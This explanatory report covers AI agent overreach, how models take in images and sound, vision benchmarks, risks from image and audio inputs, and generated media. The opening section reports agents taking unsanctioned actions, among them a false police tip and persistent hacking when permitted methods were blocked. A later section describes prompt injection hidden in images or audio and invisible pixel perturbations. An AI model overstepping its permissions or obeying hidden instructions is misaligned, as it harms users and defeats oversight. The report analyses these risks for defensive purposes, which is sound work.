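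More capable agents can clearly do more damage when they overstep, but it is less clear that they are more likely to overstep. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating example tasks. The police system marked the tip as spam. In Anthropic's three breaches, only the newest model stopped on its own, and the company says its more recent models are less likely to take destructive actions. But the breaches involved different scenarios, so they don't allow a fair comparison between models. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of unauthorised behaviour, so newer models don't always behave better.

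The AISI runs allow a closer comparison, because several models faced the same two ranges. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the five other models in none of their 44. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models of the summer, still suggests that training matters as well as capability.

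The most likely explanation is that faulty tests gave the agents opportunities, and training that rewards finishing a task made some of them keep going when the permitted methods were blocked. Companies can fix the tests fairly quickly, but changing the training is harder because persistence also makes an agent useful on long tasks. A better experiment would give successive models the same solvable task with an explicit boundary and an easy way to cross it. If newer models crossed it less often, that would be strong evidence that the tendency doesn't grow with capability.

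### Permissions and future exposure

Even a very low rate of overreach can produce many incidents if agents are widely used. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a service that completed a million tasks a day would have about 43 cases a day. Ordinary tasks rarely lead towards hacking, so the rate in everyday use may be far lower. The harm from each case depends on what the agent can access.

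In the study of 177,000 tools, Stein found that general-purpose tools for open settings such as the web rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and that 95% of those downloads were of tools that let agents act. So agents increasingly act in the places where it is hardest to define in advance what they may do. Finance also has more action tools than Stein expected from the pattern in other high-stakes work. Many of the payment tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

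Employers may not know what access their agents have. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* reports an allegation that an Accenture contractor gave a Claude Code agent login details for an internal Pentagon network, and that the agent sent them to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. Whether or not the allegation is true, any employee with a password can give it to an agent, which then has all of that employee's access for a job that may need very little of it.

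In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, argues that the risk is low in an ordinary chat but rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and leaves it unsupervised. As agents become able to handle longer tasks, companies will want to do this. They can limit the consequences by giving each task its own credentials, which expire when the task ends, and by having the database or the bank enforce the limits. An agent that books travel might get a card that works only with airlines and hotels, with an £800 limit that caps the loss if a hidden instruction or the agent's own persistence leads it to misuse the card.

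## How models take in images and sound

A language model converts a picture or recording into vectors that it processes alongside text. This conversion can discard detail. The best models now correctly answer about nine in ten university-level questions about images. In January 2026 they still did much worse than six-year-olds on simple visual puzzles, but by July the strongest models came close to adults on the same kind of puzzle when they could run code.

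### From pixels to tokens

A common encoder design cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through layers that can update each one using information from the others. After these layers, the vector for a patch of black rubber can reflect that the rubber is part of a wheel.

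Many models then merge each two-by-two group of patches, which leaves 1,024 vectors. A small network, the projector, converts each vector to the length the language model uses for text tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, that length is 5,120 numbers. The software inserts the vectors into the sequence where the picture belongs, and the language model processes them together with the question. The photograph takes up about as much context as 750 English words.

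Each text token comes from a fixed list, which has about 248,000 entries in Qwen3.8, while an image token can be any vector. The model still generates only tokens from the list, so it can accept pictures but not produce them.

After merging, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the letters in a photographed document are 8 pixels wide, one token has to represent about four letters from each line it covers. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would need almost 12,000 tokens at full size, so software often shrinks it first. If the image is shrunk to 1,024 pixels across, letters 20 pixels high on a dishwasher's rating plate end up about 5 pixels high, and even a model that reasons well may misread them.

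### An attached encoder or joint training

LLaVA, a research model from 2023, attached an existing image encoder, which had learned to match pictures with captions, to an existing language model. Its developers first trained only the projector, on about 600,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and the language model on about 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. This took little compute because the encoder and language model had already been trained. However, such an encoder has learned to keep what captions mention, so it may miss details that captions rarely include, such as which of two crossing wires leads to a lamp.

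Developers can instead train a model on text and images from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this, based on 457 models trained for the study. In early fusion, image patches go almost directly into the main network, while in late fusion they pass through a separate encoder first. Both kinds of model learned from captioned images, web pages that mix text and pictures, and plain text. The main network processed text in order but could relate each image patch to those before and after it, which worked better than processing the patches in order too.

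With equal training compute C, the two designs reached about the same loss. In both, the loss followed

L ∝ C^(−0.049),

so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Text-only GPT-3 had an almost identical exponent, −0.048. With early fusion, ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 13% on captions and 9% on text.

For each tenfold increase in compute, the best size of the main network grew by a factor of 3.4 with early fusion and 4.3 with late fusion. For a given amount of compute, early fusion therefore works best with a smaller model, which needs less computation to run but more training data. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. Adding a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, improved performance further. Some of the subnetworks specialised in images or text without being assigned to either.

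These results show that joint training scales about as predictably as training on text alone. They are weaker evidence about how well the models interpret images, because Shukor and colleagues measured loss, used images of only 224 by 224 pixels and trained no model with more than 4 billion active parameters. The comparison also doesn't cover LLaVA's shortcut of reusing pretrained models, since even the late-fusion models were trained from scratch.

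Commercial models often combine the two approaches. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI built the model by further training a text model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes K2.5's successor as natively multimodal, but the new model still has a separate vision encoder, which accounts for 401 million of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Adding images need not make a model worse at text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) claims that Qwen3-VL understands text better than comparable text-only models in several cases.

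### Speech as text and speech as tokens

The older way to build a voice assistant is to chain three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model answers in text, and another model reads the answer aloud. Any text model can go in the middle, and people can check the transcript. But the word "fine" looks the same in a transcript whether the speaker is pleased or furious. Transcripts also usually omit hesitation, laughter and background sounds such as the noise of a failing pump. The system has to detect when the user has finished speaking, often by waiting for a silence, so a pause for thought can trigger a reply.

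A model can instead process the sound itself. An audio codec compresses the recording into codes that serve as tokens. One example is Mimi, part of the speech model Moshi from the French laboratory Kyutai. Mimi takes 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second and divides them into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 1,920 measurements each. Every frame gets eight codes, which makes

12.5 frames × 8 codes = 100 tokens per second.

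*Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which adapts Moshi to Hindi, gives the data rate of the encoded audio as 1.1 kilobits per second. Each code takes 11 bits, enough to pick one of 2,048 entries in a learned table. An uncompressed recording with 16 bits per measurement would take about 350 times as much data.

Mimi's developers trained the first code in each frame to carry mainly what the speaker says. The other seven describe how the speech sounds. The first of these seven identifies the table entry closest to the sound, and each later one identifies the entry closest to the remaining error.

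An hour of speech takes 360,000 audio tokens, about 30 times as many as its transcript. Moshi limits the computation by running its large network only once per frame and using a smaller network to generate the frame's eight codes.

Moshi handles interruptions by keeping separate streams for the user's speech and its own. In each frame, it takes in eight codes of the user's speech and generates eight of its own, according to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025). It keeps receiving the user's voice while it talks, so it can stop or murmur agreement without waiting for a turn. The shortest possible delay is 160 milliseconds, because it takes one frame to collect the sound and the acoustic codes lag another frame behind. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, puts the delay at 200 milliseconds in practice, about the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

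Even Moshi relies on text. It generates a written version of its speech alongside the sound, which improves the wording. The Hindi project could leave Mimi unchanged because Mimi reproduced Hindi well enough, but the project had to build a new 32,000-token text vocabulary and retrain the model's text representations from scratch.

Researchers disagree about how the codes represent tone of voice. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) finds that the seven acoustic codes correlate strongly with the duration of sounds but not with pitch or glides in pitch. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) cites Ballier and colleagues, who argued that the same codes partly encode pitch. Mimi's reconstructed speech sounds natural, so its codes must preserve much of the pitch, perhaps in combinations that a test of individual codes would miss. A language model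 trained on the codes may still learn pitch less easily than words.

### Expert questions and children's puzzles

MMMU-Pro tests models on questions about images from 30 academic disciplines. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a separate table from 1 September, puts Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6% and the eighth-place model only 2.4 points behind.

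Gaps this small in scores mean little, because the result depends more on how the tester runs the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 89.3% in Vals AI's tests and 81.2% in Moonshot AI's.

Harder tests still separate the models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports scores on a test that combines perception with several steps of graphical reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%, while Fable 5.1, the leader in Vals AI's table, scored 46.2%. That gap of about 25 points is hard to dismiss, even though Surge AI builds tests for AI companies and so has an interest in showing that old ones no longer suffice.

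A model doesn't necessarily need to see well to answer difficult questions. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests vision with 388 puzzles that need almost no knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

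The table shows some of the tasks, with the highest score that any model reached in January.

| Task | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocks in a 3D stack, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find two identical shapes | 80% | 26.5% |
| Solve a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Match a folded paper to its pattern | 95.8% | 50% |
| Choose the right view of a 3D object | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |

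Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The age comparison is rough because all the children came from one school and the set of puzzles was short. The gap between models and adults on the full test is much more certain.

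### Why simple puzzles are hard

Coarse encoding probably causes some of the failures. If two shapes differ only in a slight curve, the encoder may give them nearly the same vectors, and later reasoning cannot recover the difference. This could explain why models are bad at finding identical shapes. It is a less convincing explanation for failures on stacks of large, clearly drawn blocks, where the difficulty is working out what lies behind the visible ones.

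Chen and colleagues put more weight on language, arguing that models convert shapes into words and then reason about the words. In one puzzle, three lines led from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. People can follow a line by eye without naming its turns, but Gemini described the cup's route as a series of turns, took the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins.

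Models can also answer from learned language patterns instead of the image. *KidVis* (2026), which introduces another set of child-level visual tasks, refers to experiments in which models made serious errors when an image contradicted what they had learned. For example, a model might report four legs on a dog drawn with five. An earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues found that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, without seeing the images.

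Chen and colleagues tested whether models do better when they draw their answers instead of putting them into words. They asked image generators to trace the path or circle the difference on the picture itself. The best one, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right overall and solved none of the mazes. This gives little reason to think that the models could find the solution and merely failed to describe it. It doesn't refute that explanation, because drawing an exact line is also difficult and the set of questions was different.

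Of the three causes, thin training data fits the later progress best. A web page may caption a picture "hedge maze" without describing the path to the centre. In January, larger models did only slightly better. Scores in the Qwen3-VL family rose from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion. Yet Qwen reports 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, both without tools. It released the two less than four months apart, in April and August 2026. They have the same number of parameters, and Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, so better training probably accounts for most of the improvement.

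That training may have been narrow. BabyVision has been public since January, and Chen and colleagues used the same method to collect another 1,400 puzzles for training. Puzzles with one right answer also suit reinforcement learning. The newer Qwen model seems to have improved much less at understanding ordinary scenes than at solving puzzles. Qwen's score rose by 37 points on BabyVision, but only from 84.1% to 85.9% on RealWorldQA, which uses ordinary photographs, and from 62.5% to 65.5% on ERQA, which tests the spatial understanding a robot needs.

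### Zooming, cropping and measuring

A model with tools can look at part of an image again by writing a few lines of code that cut out the region and enlarge it. The harness then returns the result as a new picture. If the code enlarges a region from 256 to 1,024 pixels on each side, the region gets 16 times as many tokens (1,024 instead of 64). If the software shrank the photograph before the model received it and the harness kept the original, the crop can also restore detail lost in the shrinking, though not detail that the camera missed.

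The table compares scores with and without code. The BabyVision results come from Qwen, which labels the setting with code "CI", presumably for "code interpreter". The rest come from Moonshot AI, which gave the models Python. CharXiv consists of questions about scientific charts. ZeroBench is a set of very hard visual questions, and a question counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

| Test | Model | Without code | With code |
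|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| BabyVision | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| ZeroBench | Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| ZeroBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 81.2% | 86.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CharXiv | Claude Fable 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| CharXiv | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 89.1% |

Using code removed more than half of Qwen3.8-27B's errors on BabyVision and doubled both models' scores on ZeroBench. It helped less on MMMU-Pro, where looking more closely at an image doesn't make up for missing knowledge of anatomy or music theory. A model has to learn how to use code for images, as it does for mathematics. The two Qwen models scored almost the same without code, but the newer one gained three and a half times as much from it.

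Zooming and cropping account for only part of these gains, because a model can also use Python to measure an image, for example by counting the separate areas of one colour or searching a maze for a path pixel by pixel. Someone who wants a chart read correctly won't care which method the model used. But a robot has no time to write a program when it has to catch a falling cup, so the score without code is more relevant to that task.

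### Which gaps are closing

Models that can use code now score nearly as well as adults on BabyVision. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI reported scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both with Python, compared with 94.1% for adults. The best model in January was 44 points behind adults, although it had no Python. The best open-weight score without code rose from 22% in January to at least 66% in August.

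Models remain further from full marks on tests that developers have had less opportunity to practise. The highest score on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's private test of basic perception, was 59.7%. Claude Fable 5 missed more than half of ZeroBench even with Python and five attempts per question. On the harder test from Surge AI, OpenAI's mid-priced model improved from 45% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 53.6% (GPT-6 Sol), a substantial gain for one generation but far smaller than the jump on BabyVision. Scores on a new public set of puzzles can apparently double within months, so they are a poor guide to how soon a model will judge distances reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen.

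### Long video and live conversation

A model usually takes in video as a series of still frames, and the more frames it takes in, the less detail it can keep from each. Qwen3.8 samples two frames per second by default, or 7,200 in an hour. For hour-long videos, Qwen recommends a limit of 224,000 video tokens, about 85% of the model's standard context. That leaves an average of 31 tokens per frame, compared with 1,024 for the single photograph. With 256 tokens per frame, the model could keep only one frame every four seconds and might miss a fast action such as a card trick.

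Moonshot AI reports scores of 90.0% for Kimi K3, 89.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 on Video-MME, whose clips last from 11 seconds to an hour. The models also received subtitles, so they could answer some of the questions without the pictures. Many of the clips are short, so a model that scores 90% may not be able to find one brief event in a day of security footage. A harness would probably have to search the recording and give the model a few minutes at a time.

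Live spoken conversation has no equally established score. Moshi's 200 milliseconds measures how soon it can respond, but a quick reply is no use if the user is still thinking. If someone says "Book a table for", stops for a second to count the guests, and then says "seven", an assistant that waits for half a second of silence will interrupt, while one that waits for two seconds will seem slow after every sentence. A model that processes the sound directly can use the unfinished phrase and the speaker's intonation to tell a pause from an ending, if its audio tokens preserve the intonation and its training included enough real conversations with such pauses.

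## Risks from image and audio inputs

A model that can see and hear can follow instructions hidden in pictures and recordings, help people with hands-on work, infer more from a photograph or voice than the person meant to reveal, and misinterpret what it sees or hears. The evidence is strongest for misinterpretation and weakest for help with dangerous laboratory work, because models now outscore virologists on a test but made no significant difference to how many beginners finished a series of laboratory tasks in 2025.

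### Instructions in pictures and sound

Prompt injection can reach a model through a scanned invoice, a screenshot or the soundtrack of a video. An accountant who forwards an invoice may overlook a line of small grey print that the model reads. A filter that searches incoming text won't find the line either, because the file contains only pixels. A background voice in a recorded meeting could have the same effect.

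Some attacks contain no readable words at all. Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so anyone who alters it has to replace one token with another, and a reader can usually see the change. Colours vary almost continuously. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million colour values, and each can shift by an amount too small to notice. Suppose an encoder's response were just a weighted sum of these values, with weights w₁ to wₙ, and each value could change by at most ε. The response could then change by up to

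ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Small changes to an image's pixel values can add up, and the more values there are, the larger the sum can be, so changes that are invisible in any one pixel can have a large total effect. Real encoders are more complicated than a simple sum but have the same weakness. So do models that process sound, since a recording consists of thousands of measurements per second. Defenders can't list suspicious pixels the way they can list suspicious phrases.

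Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give two further reasons why these models are vulnerable. Developers often reuse encoders from other systems, along with their known weaknesses. And because the model represents pictures and words in a shared space, a manipulated picture can end up close to an unrelated idea. Of the 65 studies they compare, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve audio, so researchers know much less about attacks through sound. In *Beyond Words* (2025), Derner and Batistič found that safety training carried over imperfectly from text to images in three models.

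### How often the attacks succeed

An agent that operates a computer receives the screen as an image, so tests of such agents include instructions that appear in that image. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was much more vulnerable in such tests than in a coding environment.

Later models resist prompt injection better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from the security company Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 known attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different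 sets of attacks, so their figures may not be comparable.

None of these results separates attacks through images from attacks through text. Training a model to resist screenshots that show a hostile sentence in readable type may do little to protect it against photographs with altered pixels. The overall rates could therefore fall while the rate for manipulated images stayed high.

Safeguards around the model also help. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and improved safeguards cut this to 1.4%. Developers can also extract the text from an image and run it through the filter they use for typed messages, which catches small grey print but misses attacks that contain no text. Limits on an agent's actions, such as a spending cap, work equally well whether an attack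 arrives in a photograph or an email.

### A virology test with pictures

Much laboratory work depends on judging results by eye. For example, biologists sort DNA fragments by length in a slab of gel, and a smear instead of a sharp band often means the sample has broken down. A text-only model has to rely on the user's description, and a beginner may not know which details matter, but a model that sees the gel can point out the smear.

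SecureBio, a biological-risk research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure this sort of troubleshooting. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, including methods that could be used for harm as well as good, but leave out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version in which 172 questions (62%) need images.

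Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, the highest score SecureBio had measured at that point, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

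The experts' average looks low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question had five statements and someone judged each independently, a score of 22% would mean getting 74% of the statements right, and 54% would mean 88%. The models' lead is still large, but the experts they outscored know a good deal.

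Scores on the VCT are not comparable with scores on other versions of the test. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses a set of 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio on which the average human score was 40%. A model score of 50% would be only slightly above the human average on that set but far above it on the VCT.

SecureBio ran its tests with OpenAI's biological content filters off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Even with safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests when SecureBio tested it after its limited release. The best systems refuse more than 90%.

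### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

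The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with models completed it, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
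| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models did help with parts of the work. The group with models finished the cell task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than twice the success rate.

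So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models on beginners, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

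### Why the test and the trial disagree

Before a model sees a VCT question, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, chosen the picture that shows it and described the experiment in the right terms. A beginner whose cells are dying may not realise it for two days, and may then photograph the wrong dish. Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

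Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to hold a pipette or keep a dish sterile. The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

The trial provides little evidence about the effect of image inputs in particular. Of the participants with models, 60% uploaded images, and those who uploaded more did no better at the cell task. Participants may have uploaded more images because they were struggling, which would hide any benefit. A trial could test the effect of images directly by giving everyone the same model but letting only half of them upload images.

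The results may also be out of date, because models have improved since mid-2025 and people have had more practice with them. A beginner who wore a camera and got corrections while working would have more tutor-like help than anyone in the trial had. Experienced biologists might gain more than beginners, since they can spot a bad answer and know what to ask next. SecureBio's specialists judged from conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks, but they had no control group and did no laboratory work.

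### Where a photograph was taken and who is in it

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even after someone removes the coordinates from the file. A model can infer the location from the style of a road sign, the plants and the shape of the roofs, and with tools it can zoom in on a shop name and search for it. In 2025 researchers led by Weidi Luo gave o3 a set of 50 photographs, and it placed 60% within a mile of the right spot. With so few photographs, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. But someone who posts ten pictures taken near home gives a stalker ten chances to locate it, and guesses that fall close together are probably right.

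Faces are even easier to match, though specialised programs do this better than language models. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best program of 2018 failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of millions of photographs, down from 4% in 2014. Pictures from street cameras are much harder to match. In 2019, NIST found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others.

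AI companies generally train their assistants not to name private individuals from their faces, but this offers little protection if the assistant can use other software. In 2024 two Harvard students connected camera glasses to a commercial face search engine and a language model. The search engine matched the faces, so the model only had to extract names and addresses from the resulting web pages.

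Searching camera footage used to require someone to watch it. If a model samples one frame every ten seconds, at 256 tokens per frame, a full day of footage from one camera takes about 2.2 million tokens. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million tokens, that costs less than $5, compared with $480 for a guard paid $20 an hour to watch the same footage in real time. The user can also search for things no one thought of in advance, such as everyone who stopped outside a particular clinic.

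Scale also makes false alarms a serious problem. If a city uses a program to compare 200,000 passing faces a day with a watchlist of 1,000 people, the program makes 200 million comparisons. If it wrongly matches one pair in a million, it produces about 200 false alarms a day, probably far more than the number of wanted people who walk past.

### Emotion and health in a voice

There is much weaker evidence that machines can recognise what someone feels. HuBERT, a speech model Meta released in 2021, correctly identified which of four emotions was expressed in about 68% of clips on a standard test. Newer models do better, but the clips came from actors, who express anger more clearly than an employee does in a meeting with her manager.

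Even a better detector would make many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. If 5% of callers are in distress, and a program correctly classifies 80% of those callers and 80% of the rest, it flags 4% of all callers correctly and 19% wrongly. About one in six flagged callers is in distress. Researchers have also reported signs of depression and Parkinson's disease in recorded speech, often from small samples. If the patients and the healthy volunteers were recorded in different rooms, a model may learn to recognise the room instead of the disease.

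An unreliable inference can still do harm. An insurer that charges people more when their voices sound depressed harms those it misjudges as well as those it judges correctly.

### Legal limits

The EU has the most specific rules. Its AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025, distinguishes between uses.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Untargeted collection of faces from the web or cameras to build a recognition database | banned |
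| Inferring emotion from a face or voice at work or in education | banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, religion, political views or sexual orientation from biometric data | banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | banned, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack |
| Face recognition in recorded footage | not banned in general, but classed as high-risk |
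| Inferring a customer's emotion from her voice | not banned, but classed as high-risk |

The Act doesn't ban working out where a photograph was taken. EU data protection law limits what companies may do with such information but doesn't cover purely private activity, so a stalker who uses an assistant at home would usually have to be prosecuted under other laws. The United States has no comparable federal law. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a face scan or voiceprint, but most states have weaker rules or none.

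### Misread scans, charts and labels

Models can misread images even when no one is trying to deceive them. In 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult diagnoses from X-rays and other scans. Qualified radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while GPT-5, the best model they tested, got 30%. The models missed abnormalities, reported some that weren't there, and put real ones in the wrong place. Later that year the group reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 51%, which was higher than the trainees' score.

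The cases were deliberately difficult, so the 49% error rate doesn't apply to an ordinary chest X-ray. A doctor would normally also have the patient's history and earlier scans. But high scores on medical image questions can overstate how well a model interprets images, because models can often guess the answer from the wording, as they did on general university-level questions with the images removed.

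Models do much better on charts, but even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over many questions. Claude Fable 5 scores 93.5% on scientific charts when using code. At that rate, an analyst who asked one question about each of 20 similar charts would get 20 right answers only 26% of the time, if the errors were independent. Nothing in the finished summary would distinguish the one or two wrong numbers from the rest.

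If software shrinks a photograph of a prescription until the decimal point in "1.0 mg" disappears, the model may read 10 mg, a tenfold overdose. When a label is blurred, a model may fill in a plausible number, whereas a person who can't read it usually says so. Asking the same model again won't help much if it gets the same blurred pixels, but a higher-resolution crop gives it new information. A pharmacy system can also reject any dose outside the permitted range without interpreting the picture.

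### Which risks have the best evidence

Ordinary error comes first because it appears in every test of perception and requires no ill intent. Privacy comes second. Researchers have directly measured location finding and face matching, but there is much less evidence for claims about emotion and health. Hidden instructions come third because the attacks clearly work in tests, but the published success rates combine image and text attacks and are falling quickly. Help with dangerous laboratory work comes last because the only trial was inconclusive and used models that are now more than a year old. This risk also has the worst possible outcome, so a larger trial of current models, with both experienced biologists and beginners, would be more useful than another set of test scores.

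## Generated images, voices and video and their risks

In most tests, people recognise generated images, voices and video only a little more often than they would by guessing. The best-documented harm is sexual imagery, which almost anyone with a photograph of a person can now make. Criminals also use cloned voices and faces, but official loss figures mix these with other uses of AI. Researchers have found little sign that deepfakes, generated media that imitate real people, changed the results of recent elections. Labels built into files help only if the company behind the generator cooperates and nobody removes the labels.

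### How models make pictures, video and speech

Most image and video generators work by diffusion. In training, software mixes a picture x with random noise ε in varying proportions:

x_a = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε.

The picture is clean at a = 1 and pure noise at a = 0. The network receives the mixture, the value of a and a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, typically over a few dozen steps. The user's description guides every prediction. Rough shapes appear before details such as eyelashes. Video generators process a block of frames together, which helps keep a running dog's spots the same from frame to frame.

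A language model can also produce a picture token by token, and a decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. OpenAI says GPT-4o generates images this way. Other systems combine token prediction with diffusion. Transfusion, a research model Meta published in 2024, uses one network to predict text one token at a time and to make images by diffusion.

Putting image generation inside a language model lets people edit images through conversation. The photograph, the earlier versions and the request are all in the model's context, so a user can ask for a red coat and then for the same coat on a different street. Such edits used to take image software and some practice, but now someone with no editing skill can alter a photograph of a classmate.

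Voice-cloning software reads typed text aloud in the voice of a recorded speaker. It either converts the recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, or puts the recording's audio tokens at the start of a sequence and has the model continue in the same voice. In 2023, Microsoft's research model VALL-E needed only a three-second recording.

### Recognising a cloned voice

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 British listeners 80 sentences, half spoken by real people and half by clones of their voices. The researchers had made each clone with a commercial tool from about four minutes of speech. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, according to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones, Study Finds*. On average they were right 52% of the time,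 barely better than chance. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which probably made the real voices harder to recognise.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested two groups, 604 listeners in total, on voice clones of 220 Americans. One group heard pairs of clips and had to decide whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some clips were AI-generated. The median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83% of pairs, but confused two similar-sounding real people in only 11%. The other group, who knew about the clones and had to spot them, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

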